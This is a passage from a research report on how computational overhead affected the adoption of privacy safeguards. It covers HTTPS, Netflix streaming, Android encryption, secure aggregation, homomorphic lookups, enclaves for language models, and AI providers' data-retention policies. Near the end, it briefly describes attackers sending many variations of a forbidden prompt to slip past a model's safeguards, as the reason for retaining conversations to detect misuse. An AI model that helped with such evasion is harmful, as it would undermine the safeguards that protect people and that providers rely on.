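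Many operators thought the handshake too expensive to use everywhere. In 2008, Matthew Petach wrote on a mailing list for network operators that the cost of full-time SSL often exceeds the revenue it brings in, and predicted that Gmail would find this out once it had as many users as Yahoo. *SSLShader*, a 2011 paper by Jang, Han and colleagues, also attributed the low use of SSL to server costs. One processor core could answer more than 10,000 unencrypted requests per second but at most 2,000 encrypted ones.

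Google had already reported a far lower figure. It made HTTPS the default for all Gmail users in January 2010 and added no machines to do so. ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), a write-up of a talk on this work, puts the overhead at less than 1% of processor load and less than 2% of network traffic.

The two sources differ mainly in their baselines. Google's engineers measured about 1,500 handshakes per second on one core, which is close to Jang and colleagues' figure. Going from 10,000 requests per second to 2,000 adds 0.4 milliseconds to each request. That is a fivefold slowdown for a server that sends small files in 0.1 milliseconds, but only 1% for one that takes 40 milliseconds to search a mailbox and build a page. Browsers can also resume an earlier session, which skips the public-key calculation. Google's engineers were more concerned about delay, because a full handshake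 needed two extra round trips between browser and server.

HTTPS accounted for only 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). If computation had been the main obstacle, HTTPS should have spread more quickly after 2010. The table combines figures from that paper with others from Threatpost, BetaNews' *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic* (2017) and Let's Encrypt (2025).

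| Date | Browser | Page loads over HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chrome on Android | 29% | Threatpost |
| October 2015 | Firefox | 38% | BetaNews |
| October 2016 | Chrome on Android / Windows | 42% / 53% | Threatpost |
| February 2017 | Firefox | 53% | BetaNews |
| About 2020 | Firefox, worldwide | About 80% | Let's Encrypt |
| About 2020 | Chrome, most systems | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
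| October 2025 | Chrome on Linux / Windows | 84% / 95% | Thompson and colleagues |
| October 2025 | The same, public sites only | 97% / 98% | Thompson and colleagues |

The rows for different browsers are not strictly comparable, because the result depends on how people browse and what the browser counts. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) describes two people who open the same nine unencrypted search results from an encrypted search page. The person who opens them in new tabs gets an HTTPS share of 10%, while the person who returns to the search page with the back button, reloading it each time, gets 50%.

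Several things changed at about the same time. Felt and colleagues trace the industry's campaign for HTTPS to public reports of surveillance and tampering. In August 2014, Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher, although this affected less than 1% of searches (Google, 2014). A site also needs a certificate, a signed file that proves its identity, and in September 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates with automated software. By January 2017 it had more than 20 million active certificates. Large hosting companies such as WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace switched on HTTPS for the sites they host. The owners of those sites did not have to do anything, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (quoted in Price, 2016, *EFF*).

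Firefox's HTTPS share had already risen by about 15 points in 16 months when Chrome and Firefox began warning users about typing passwords into unencrypted pages in early 2017. The warnings therefore can't explain that rise, while free certificates and hosting defaults fit its timing well. Legal pressure was narrow because the White House required HTTPS for federal websites but not for private companies.

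The sites that still lack HTTPS are the best evidence that getting certificates was a bigger obstacle than computation. Most of Chrome's remaining unencrypted page loads go to private addresses, such as those of home routers or a company's internal pages. Encrypting these connections takes no more computation than encrypting public ones, but getting a certificate is complicated because nobody uniquely owns an address like 192.168.0.1. Among public sites, Thompson and colleagues found that for many organisations the switch was not especially hard but had not received attention.

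Chrome's developers decided that the last few per cent of web traffic would not become encrypted without pressure. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October 2026 that the browser now asks all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection to a public site. In a trial, the median user saw less than one such warning a week. In 2015, users would have seen the warning on most pages and found it unbearable, so Chrome could introduce it only after encryption was widespread.

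### Netflix encrypted its video after counting the cost

Netflix is the clearest case of a company that refused encryption because of overhead. Watson (2014), who worked on streaming standards at Netflix, reported that several servers lost between 30% and 53% of their capacity in a test where they delivered video only over HTTPS, equivalent to a 1.4- to 2.1-fold slowdown. Watson estimated the cost at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year and wrote that Netflix could not absorb the loss in the short term.

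The benefit was also limited. Netflix already used HTTPS for passwords and payment details, and copy protection already encrypted the video files. Encrypting the stream would mainly hide what a customer was watching.

Much of the slowdown came from copying data. Without HTTPS, the operating system's kernel sends a video file from its own memory straight to the network, without passing the contents through the web server. Ordinary TLS software runs inside the web server, so the kernel has to copy the video there for encryption and then copy it back. Enclaves lose time in a similar way when data passes through the bounce buffer between processor and GPU.

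Netflix's engineers moved the encryption into the kernel, so data no longer had to leave the kernel to be encrypted. They also chose a cipher that goes through the data once instead of twice. *Improving High–Bandwidth TLS in the FreeBSD kernel* (Stewart and Long) reports tests of these changes on three servers with live traffic. The oldest design with flash storage went from 22–23 gigabits per second to about 25.5 at the same processor load. A newer one went from 29–30 to about 36, the limit of its network connection, while its processor load fell from over 70% to about 50%.

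Later network cards could encrypt data as they sent it. *Serving Netflix Video at 400Gb/s on FreeBSD* (Gallatin, 2021) shows that this halves the memory traffic needed to send 50 GB (400 gigabits) of video per second, compared with encryption in the kernel. *The "other" FreeBSD optimizations used by Netflix to serve video at 800Gb/s* (Gallatin, 2022) also gives the memory traffic for encryption in the web server program and the speed that one server reached with each design.

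| Where encryption happens | Memory traffic needed for 400 Gb/s | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|
| Web server program | About 400 GB/s | 90 Gb/s |
| Kernel | About 200 GB/s | 240 Gb/s |
| Network card | About 100 GB/s | 375 Gb/s |

The server's memory could move only about 150 GB per second, so only the last design could come close to 400 gigabits per second. Even unencrypted video would have to travel from disk to memory and from memory to the card, which accounts for all 100 GB per second of that design's memory traffic. Encryption on the card therefore adds almost none. With its first firmware, however, the card sustained only 150 gigabits per second, less than the kernel software, and it took two firmware updates to reach 380.

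Falling overhead made encryption affordable, but Netflix committed to it before most of the reduction had happened. In April 2015, six months after the first test, Watson (2015) announced that Netflix would introduce HTTPS for its site and its video over the coming year. Watson wrote that the cost was still "significant" but well justified by the gain in privacy. Stewart and Long later described the work finished by then as only a small improvement. The engineers expected to reduce the overhead further, and they did, but the company also seems to have become more willing to accept the cost.

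Outside pressure may have helped. Watson's 2014 test came from a dispute over whether web standards should allow protected video only on encrypted pages. Watson argued that standards alone could not overcome such costs. In the same week as Netflix's announcement, Techdirt's *Netflix Moving To Encrypted Streams* (2015) reported that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, planned to reserve new browser features for encrypted sites. A video company that stayed with HTTP would have faced growing restrictions, which gave it a reason to switch as important as the engineering that reduced the overhead.

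### Android's rule set a minimum speed

Google's rules for Android phones contain something close to a condition that ties the adoption of encryption to its overhead. Manufacturers must follow a compatibility document that lists what a device "should" or "must" do.

In 2014, Google planned to have new phones with Android 5 encrypt their storage by default. Reviewers then found that encryption made storage much slower on some of the first devices. Google settled for recommending default encryption ("very strongly", 9to5Google reports) instead of requiring it, and few phones other than its own Nexus models encrypted by default. The slowdown came from AES, the standard cipher for stored data. Many processors have special instructions to speed up AES, but cheap phones often lacked them and had to run the cipher in ordinary software.

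Android 6 turned the recommendation into a requirement in 2015, but only phones that could run AES faster than 50 MiB per second (a MiB is about a million bytes) had to encrypt by default. The Register (2015) notes that devices with little memory were also exempt. Sophos News (2015) pointed out that budget phones might therefore stay unencrypted.

The rule limits the time added per megabyte, at 20 milliseconds, and not the slowdown. If a phone reads data first and decrypts it afterwards,

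s = 1 + (storage speed / cipher speed).

If a phone decrypts at 50 MiB per second, encryption makes reads take 5 times as long when its storage reads 200 MiB per second, but only 1.5 times as long when its storage reads 25 MiB per second. With AES instructions that run at 1,000 MiB per second, reads from the faster storage would take 1.2 times as long. These storage speeds are invented, and a phone that reads and decrypts at the same time would slow down less, but the example shows that the same threshold can permit very different slowdowns.

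The threshold stayed in place for several years. The Android rules' chapter *9.9. Data Storage Encryption* repeats it for version 8. The version 9 chapter adds that speed must be measured with the fastest AES technology on the device, so a manufacturer could not claim the exemption by testing without the chip's AES instructions. Android also let older models keep their exemption if a software update could not make them comply, so many users got the protection of each stricter rule only when they bought a new phone.

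A faster cipher removed the need to exempt slow phones from Android's encryption requirement. One revision of the rules allowed slow phones to use Speck128, a light cipher designed at the US National Security Agency (NSA), but still required AES on phones that could run it at 50 MiB per second. Many cryptographers distrusted Speck because of its origin, and Google switched to its own design, Adiantum, which it announced in 2019. Adiantum encrypts most of the data with additions, rotations and other simple operations that any processor does quickly, and uses AES only once for each block of storage. From Android 10, released that year, Google required encryption on new phones whatever their AES speed.

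Overhead explains which phones were exempt from Google's encryption rule and why the exemption ended. Manufacturers of faster phones complied because they would otherwise have lost access to Google's version of Android, including its app store. If Google had not had that power, some manufacturers would probably have left encryption off to make their phones seem faster in reviews.

### Post-quantum key exchange spread faster than signatures

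Post-quantum cryptography replaces the public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break. In a secure web connection, the browser and server use public-key methods to agree on a secret key, and the server uses public-key signatures to prove its identity.

The usual version of post-quantum key exchange, ML-KEM-768, adds only about 1.2 KB to the browser's first message and 1.1 KB to the server's reply. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large network company, used post-quantum key exchange. Most site owners took no part in the decision to adopt it, because browser makers and network companies switched it on for them.

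Signatures are a bigger burden. An ordinary elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, and one with the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard, takes up 2,420. A typical web connection needs five signatures and two public keys, which would come to

5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes,

compared with about 450 today. A server can usually send about 14,600 bytes on a new connection before it has to wait for a reply, so the larger signatures could add a round trip. The ImperialViolet post described the same problem in 2010, when the limit was only three packets and Bank of America's four certificates, at 4,914 bytes, exceeded it.

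Browser makers' answer is Merkle tree certificates, in which a certificate authority arranges many certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top. Each site then sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the tree. For a million certificates, the proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, provided the browser already has the signed top. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that Chrome is working with authorities to make these certificates available in early 2027. In December 2026, ordinary sites still could not rely on them, although post-quantum key exchange was already in wide use.

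Size only partly explains this difference. An eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, so a new key exchange protects data being sent now. An attacker forging a signature to impersonate a website needs a quantum computer at the time of the connection. Companies therefore had less reason to hurry with signatures. New certificates also need cooperation from certificate authorities, whereas one browser maker and one network company can introduce a key exchange between themselves.

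### In December 2026 the threat changed

On 2 December 2026, the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged other organisations to speed up their own migration. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that anything protected by RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography, could be at risk.

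The reason was the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models had found. Few people outside the companies could judge how serious these were. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat.

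Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless said in their joint statement of 5 December that they were bringing the migration of their systems forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Nothing in the statement suggests that migration had become cheaper. The new signatures were as large as before, and a rushed migration usually costs more than a gradual one. In terms of the adoption condition, the companies' estimate of the loss they could prevent had risen.

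This is the best evidence in these histories that a change in threat can lead to adoption by itself. But the case is unusually favourable, because both companies had seen the weaknesses at first hand. A company that knows only that an unspecified danger exists may react less strongly. The statement also describes a planned migration, which neither company had completed when the statement was published.

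Google used its control of Chrome to make others replace certificates. From 15 March 2027, the browser will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on a certificate authority's P-256 key, a common elliptic-curve type. Site owners got just over three months' notice, compared with a year for the warning about unencrypted pages. Replacement certificates can still use an older method because post-quantum ones are not ready. Enclaves may need a similar change, since Intel's TDX attestations also carry P-256 signatures.

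### Slowdowns of 2 and slowdowns of 10,000

Among AI safeguards, enclaves most resemble these cases. With unadapted software, they slow a language model by a factor of up to about 2.2, close to Netflix's initial slowdown, and often for the same reason, which is that data has to be moved. Netflix's experience suggests that a large operator can remove most of such a slowdown within a few years if it assigns engineers to the problem and hardware makers cooperate.

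Homomorphic encryption has a far larger overhead than the encryption in these histories. Netflix's server became about four times faster between the first and last designs in the table above. The same improvement would cut a 10,000-fold slowdown to about 2,400-fold, and reaching Netflix's original slowdown of about twofold would take a 5,000-fold improvement. Free certificates and browser warnings would not make up for that difference, because a provider would need thousands of times as many GPUs to serve the same customers.

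HTTPS also adds far less work than homomorphic encryption because it encrypts only what crosses the network, and a 300-token answer is a kilobyte or two of text. The server decrypts the prompt and runs the model at full speed, so encryption is a tiny part of the total computation. Homomorphic encryption adds overhead to every multiplication inside the model, and the AES instructions that sped up HTTPS and phone encryption don't speed up those calculations.

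Defaults and platform power may not carry over to AI either. A browser can detect whether a site uses HTTPS and warn the user before sending anything, but it can't detect whether a chatbot's provider reads prompts on its servers unless the provider offers an attestation and the browser has a list of acceptable software to check it against. Google could set a rule for phone makers because they depended on Android. No company has comparable power over how the largest AI developers run their own models, although a cloud company or a big customer could demand enclaves in a contract.

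Finally, all four histories are about encryption that succeeded or is close to succeeding, so they can't show how often safeguards with little computational overhead fail. Software for encrypting email between sender and recipient, for example, has existed since 1991 and runs in a fraction of a second, but few people use it, because both sides have to install it and look after their keys.

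## Private machine learning at Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta all use cryptographic safeguards in products that rely on machine learning. They use homomorphic encryption and MPC only for small steps, such as a sum or a database lookup. When a large language model has to process private data on a server, Apple, Google and Meta run the model in an enclave or something similar.

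### How Google's phones add up hidden numbers

Google trains many of the models in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones, on what people type, using federated learning. Each phone uses its own data to compute changes to the model and sends only those changes to a server, which averages the changes from many phones and sends out an improved model. But the changes can reveal the data behind them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, warn that a server could sometimes work out individual words that a user had typed. They designed secure aggregation, a form of MPC that reveals only the sum of the phones' changes to the server.

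Suppose three phones hold the numbers 5, 7 and 4, and arithmetic wraps around at 100. Each pair of phones agrees on a random mask, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. Let the masks be 30 for phones A and B, 45 for A and C, and 60 for B and C. The phones then send:

- A: 5 + 30 + 45 = 80
- B: 7 − 30 + 60 = 37
- C: 4 − 45 − 60 = −101, which wraps to 99

The total is 216, which wraps to 16, the sum of 5, 7 and 4. The masks have cancelled, and none of the three messages reveals anything by itself.

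If phone C loses its connection before it sends anything, its masks with A and B no longer cancel. The phones therefore give each other shares of their secret keys beforehand, so that enough of the remaining phones can help the server reconstruct C's masks and remove them. But if C's message then arrives late, the server could unmask it. To prevent this, each phone adds a second mask of its own. The others help remove that mask only if the phone has finished, and they never reveal both kinds of mask for the same phone.

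Bonawitz and colleagues wanted to at most double each phone's traffic, because mobile data is expensive, and they succeeded. Traffic grows by a factor of 1.73 with 1,024 phones that each send about a million 16-bit numbers, and by a factor of 1.98 with 16,384 phones that each send about 17 million. Most of the increase comes from making room for the sum rather than from encryption. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can be 26 bits long, so every phone has to send 26 bits per number instead of 16, which alone increases traffic by a factor of 1.63. The masks add hardly any traffic because the phones exchange only short keys and generate the long masks from them.

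The server's computing time is a bigger problem, especially when phones drop out. These are the times for adding up lists of 100,000 numbers:

| Phones that drop out | 500 phones | 1,000 phones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 4.9 s |
| 10% | 62 s | 181 s |
| 30% | 143 s | 414 s |

When a phone drops out, the server has to regenerate the mask that phone shared with each remaining phone. If 100 of 1,000 phones drop out, the server has to regenerate 100 × 900 = 90,000 masks. Phones often lose their connections, so the slower runs with dropouts are the realistic ones.

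### Most keyboard models did without it

Later protocols reduced this overhead. In the original design, each phone's computing and traffic grow in proportion to the number of phones. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, cut this growth to a power of the logarithm of that number. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, credit this kind of improvement with making secure aggregation usable for several keyboard models. Google launched secure aggregation for English with a model of about 1,000 parameters that triggers corrections as people type, and also used it to train language models of about 3 million parameters.

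Even so, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google had used secure aggregation to train only two of the more than twenty language models it had put into Gboard, those for English in the United States and Spanish in Spain. The paper calls training with secure aggregation "notably slower", without giving a figure. Part of the difficulty was that Xu and colleagues wanted at least 6,500 phones in every round of training. Under the 2017 protocol, the server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, so going from 1,000 phones to 6,500 could raise it about 42-fold.

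Google needed such large groups for differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. It required this technique for all new Gboard language models. But differential privacy doesn't stop the server from seeing each phone's update, so for models without secure aggregation, Google relied on an isolated server, access controls and code reviews. These measures avoid the slowdown, but users have to trust Google to enforce them.

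### Why Google moved the work into enclaves

Google's researchers give several reasons besides overhead for replacing this system. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, presents enclaves as a way to overcome the "fragility and overhead" of combining cryptography with noise added on the phones. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues object to MPC's "scalability challenges and susceptibility to Sybil attacks". In a Sybil attack, the operator adds fake phones. If 999 of 1,000 phones are fake and report zero, the sum is the one real user's number, and the masks don't hide it.

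Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) add in *Federated Learning in Practice* that federated learning on phones is "often possible but seldom easy". The server has to assemble a group of phones and decide how long to wait for the slow ones. Small changes in one part of the system can cause sudden failures elsewhere. Phones also limit the model to about 10 to 20 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a small language model has today. Most of these problems come from computing on millions of unreliable phones, so faster cryptography would not have solved them.

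In the new system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and enclaves on Google's servers do the training. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a key service that also runs in enclaves releases the decryption key only to programs that Google has listed in a public log. Each phone checks the log before it uploads anything. Outsiders can read the programs and confirm that they add the promised noise, which was not possible with the old server.

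The results for two keyboard models were:

| | Old system | Enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model, phones that contributed data | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days |
| English model, training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| English model, privacy loss (lower is better) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

In the old system, 20.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available for the Japanese model never received work, and another 6.5 million started but could not finish. Uploading data takes much less computation than training on it, so interruptions became rare in the new system. In a live test of the English model with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed at about the same speed and changed about as many suggestions as they did with its predecessor.

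The enclave was faster than the older private system, which was Google's alternative to it. But this comparison doesn't measure how much the enclave slows the work, because the two systems do most of their computing in different places. Neither paper on the new design gives a slowdown against the same servers with protection off. Eichner and colleagues report only that preliminary tests showed more overhead for programs that move a lot of data than for programs that mostly compute.

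Users' typing data used to stay on the phone, but now an encrypted copy goes to Google. Someone who breaks the enclave could read the data itself, where previously they could only have seen changes to a model. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their design because, they argue, such attacks require great sophistication and have no known remedy. The inexpensive TEE.fail attack has since weakened the claim about sophistication.

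Meta made a similar choice. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes Papaya, a 2022 Meta system in which phones send updates to Intel SGX enclaves, which add them up. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) compares MPC between several servers with enclaves for collecting statistics, and also chooses SGX, despite its speed and memory overhead.

### Google brings secure aggregation back

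In May 2026, Google announced that it was combining the two methods. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system for measuring how well SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content, works on people's phones. Each phone encrypts its statistics in a way that lets the server add up the ciphertexts, and small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt only the total. The aggregation runs inside an enclave, and each person's data stays encrypted even there.

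Google added secure aggregation to an enclave that already worked, which suggests that computing overhead alone does not explain the technique's limited use. Gascón and Raykova blame the need for phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. With the new protocol, a phone sends its data in a single message. They also want a second layer of protection because they expect researchers to keep finding security flaws in enclaves. The overhead of this extra layer is manageable because the server only has to add numbers. Secure aggregation could not run the training that Google has moved into enclaves, because that training needs the original data.

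### Microsoft and Apple encrypt a small lookup

Microsoft's Edge browser has included Password Monitor since 2021, which warns users if a saved password appears in a list of leaked ones. To avoid revealing users' passwords to Microsoft or handing out a list that criminals could use, the browser encrypts the password with homomorphic encryption. The server compares the encrypted password with the list, and only the browser can decrypt the result.

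A standard way to compare encrypted values is to subtract each entry in the list from the hidden number and multiply the differences. If the leaked values are 3, 8 and 12 and the user's is 8, the server computes

(8 − 3) × (8 − 8) × (8 − 12) = 0.

A result of zero means there is a match. For a user whose value is 9, the result is −18, and the server multiplies it by a random number so that it reveals nothing about the list except that 9 is not on it. Multiplying 1,000 differences in pairs takes only ten successive rounds of multiplication, so the server can finish before the ciphertext needs bootstrapping.

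Apple uses homomorphic encryption more widely. Thinkst's *Apple's Real World Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (2025), a summary of a conference talk, lists features in Photos, Safari, Mail and the Phone app. In the Phone app, the iPhone can ask a directory who is calling without revealing the number. Suppose the directory has four entries, with the values 20, 35, 50 and 65, and the phone wants the third. It encrypts the list (0, 0, 1, 0), and the server multiplies each entry by the matching number and adds the results:

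20 × 0 + 35 × 0 + 50 × 1 + 65 × 0 = 50.

The server computes the answer without identifying the entry it came from. It must process every entry, because skipping one would require information about which entry the user wants. This would be slow for a large directory, so designers split the directory into parts and have the phone specify which one it needs. If a directory of 10 million numbers is split into 1,000 equal parts, the server processes 10,000 entries, and the request reveals only that the caller's number is among them.

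Visual search in Apple's Photos app works similarly. *Combining machine learning and homomorphic encryption in the Apple ecosystem* describes how the phone privately searches an index of landmarks for places that look like the one in a photo. A neural network on the phone, running without encryption, turns the relevant part of the photo into a short list of numbers. The phone encrypts this list, and the server measures how similar it is to the list for each landmark. If the server searched 10,000 landmarks with 128 numbers each, it would need 1.28 million multiplications, compared with about 8 billion for Llama-3-8B to produce one token.

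The ciphertexts are also much smaller than those for language models. Apple uses BFV, a relative of CKKS that works with exact whole numbers, and rounds the numbers from each photo to 8 bits. It published its software in 2024 so that other developers could build similar features, as BigDATAwire's *Homomorphic Encryption Library Open Sourced by Apple* (2024) reports. One of the library's ready-made settings has polynomials with 4,096 coefficients and a modulus of 83 bits, so the size of a full ciphertext is

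2 × 4,096 × 83 bits ≈ 85 KB.

A phone can send 85 KB in a fraction of a second. Apple describes its server lookups as private, efficient and scalable, which is plausible for tasks of this size. That doesn't show that Apple could run its language models the same way, since the largest ciphertexts in Cachemir, the language-model system, are about 340 times as large.

### Language models run in protected clouds

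Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests that are too difficult for the phone. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. All three companies promise that they cannot read the data while their servers process it. Daly, Xiao and colleagues still listed the three systems in September 2026 as ones that run language models for phone users, and noted that their guarantees and openness to inspection vary.

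None of the three companies seems to have published how many requests its system handles or how much the protection slows it down. Apple's servers use its own chips, in which the processor and GPU share memory, so they shouldn't need a bounce buffer between the two. Google runs its models on its own AI chips, called TPUs. Measurements on Nvidia's hardware are therefore little help in estimating either company's overhead.

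Meta's design uses GPUs in confidential mode. Enclaves lose more throughput on short answers, so the overhead for Meta's summaries is probably higher than the lowest published figures. Meta also runs a second model in an enclave to check the summaries against its rules, because its staff cannot look at them. A benchmark that compares one model with and without protection would not count this extra computation.

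These companies also spend money on problems unrelated to speed. Apple takes X-ray and optical images of its circuit boards during manufacturing to detect tampering. It also sends requests through relays run by other companies, so that an attacker who has broken into one server can't direct a chosen person's requests to it. The security firm Trail of Bits examined Meta's system and found that an attacker with physical access could extract a key and reuse an old attestation indefinitely, a flaw Meta then fixed. The firm also warned that outsiders could not confirm that the running software matched the source code it had reviewed. By late 2025, Meta had only partly solved that problem.

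WhatsApp is the clearest example of why a company would accept all this. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipient can read them. If Meta ran the summaries on ordinary servers, it could read the messages, and WhatsApp would lose the privacy it advertises. *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that phone assistants from Google and Apple also bring AI into people's private messages. For such features, the realistic alternative to a protected server is often a weaker model on the phone or no feature at all. Under the adoption condition given earlier, the benefit of the enclave is then the value of the whole feature, which can justify a much larger slowdown than a small price premium could.

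### Why companies that control the device could move first

An attestation protects users only if something checks it. Apple can build the check into the iPhone's operating system, so that the phone won't send data to a server running the wrong software. Users don't have to understand attestation or install anything. A company that offers its chatbot through a web browser can't easily build in such a check.

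The phone also reduces the amount of protected work because it can answer easy requests itself and send only the difficult ones to the cloud, so a given slowdown affects fewer requests. The phone's owner has already paid for the processor that handles the easy ones. Apple earns most of its money from selling devices and services, so it loses little by being unable to read prompts.

Designing chips was an advantage mainly because suitable ones were hard to buy. As late as 2024, Eichner and colleagues described support for enclaves on GPUs and TPUs as "very limited". Apple designs its own chips, so it could add protection to its servers without waiting for a supplier. But Meta, which makes neither the phones nor the GPUs that Private Processing runs on, launched before Google, which designs both phones and AI chips. Meta controls the WhatsApp app, which can check the server. Once a company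 can buy GPUs with a confidential mode, controlling the software on users' devices therefore seems to matter more than designing the hardware.

### Advertising measurement does not follow the overhead

Advertising is a test of whether companies keep the safeguards that need little computation and drop those that need a lot. An advertising company knows who saw an advertisement, and a shop knows who bought the product and how much they spent. Both want to know the total spending of people who saw the advertisement, but neither wants to share its list. Google developed an MPC protocol for this problem, used it to measure advertising, and released a version called Private Join and Compute in 2019.

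The protocol is much slower than comparing two unencrypted lists, but the delay matters little because nobody needs the report immediately. The two parties are separate businesses with their own reasons to keep their data from each other, so nobody has to find an independent second operator. The result is a single total, so the companies don't need to run a large model under encryption.

Google's later tools for measuring advertising in Chrome used enclaves to add up encrypted reports from browsers. Enclaves have low overhead, but Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire the tools because few companies had adopted them. Google had designed them to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another, but earlier that year it had decided to keep those cookies in Chrome. Advertisers could therefore keep using cookies, and switching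 to the new tools would have required them to rebuild their measurement systems and accept less detailed data.

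## What Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and smaller providers have adopted

Apple, Google and Meta put language models in enclaves for features in their own phones and apps. Companies whose main business is selling access to a model have moved more slowly. By early December 2026, Cohere offered a hosted service that runs inside enclaves, OpenAI was testing one with a few customers, and Anthropic had published a design but does not appear to have launched a product based on it. Several small providers run all their models in enclaves, but they handle a tiny share of the traffic. In their public disagreement, Anthropic and OpenAI focused on how to catch people who misuse a model when nobody at the company can read what they type, and barely discussed the speed of enclaves.

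### Anthropic's design of 2025

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic described an enclave-based service that would hide a customer's prompts from both the developer and the cloud company, and the developer's weights from the cloud company. Overhead influenced the choice of enclaves. In a footnote, the two firms ruled out homomorphic encryption as too immature for the scale and performance that inference needs.

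A developer can adopt either half of the design, protection for weights or protection for prompts, without the other. If the cloud company decrypts prompts before passing them to the enclave, the system protects only the weights. Protecting prompts also depends on the software inside the enclave, which could copy them elsewhere. The paper therefore calls for everyone involved to be able to inspect the source code. It also suggests reproducible builds, so that two parties can compile the same source and check that they get identical programs. This work takes about the same effort whether the enclave runs 1% or 50% slower. *OpenPcc*, published a year later, describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

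### Thirty days of prompts

Anthropic's next large decision about business data went the opposite way. From 9 June 2026, it kept all prompts and answers for 30 days if they involved Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, two versions of its most capable model at the time. Little changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. But Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that using these models would void a business's negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out.

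Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the company retains conversations because some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker might, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record of it cannot link the variations to one another. Anthropic limited the intrusion on privacy by letting a small group of approved reviewers see conversations only after an automated flag or at the customer's written request.

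Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues analysed, although here the costly safety measure was reading data rather than hiding it.

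OpenAI, the main competitor, did not follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, it promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its past prompts on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across the prompts and alerts OpenAI only to the category and severity of suspected misuse.

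A day later, a member of Anthropic's technical staff appeared to confirm that the company was preparing something similar, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September and released a public beta in November. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

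Customers seem to have had the most influence on this change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes talks with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Many operate under rules about who may see legal, medical or financial material, and they have to notify their own customers and update contracts if they add another company that holds their data. Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, which suspended for them a measure it had called essential only weeks before. OpenAI's preview may have hurried the announcement, but Anthropic must have begun consulting customers before the preview, because talks with 100 companies take longer than a day.

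Storing the logs costs very little. The bank in the earlier example uses 20 trillion tokens a year and pays $10 million for them. In 30 days it uses about 1.6 trillion tokens, or 6.6 TB at four bytes each. If cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the bank pays about $130 a month to keep them. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

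### Who holds the logs and who can read a prompt in use

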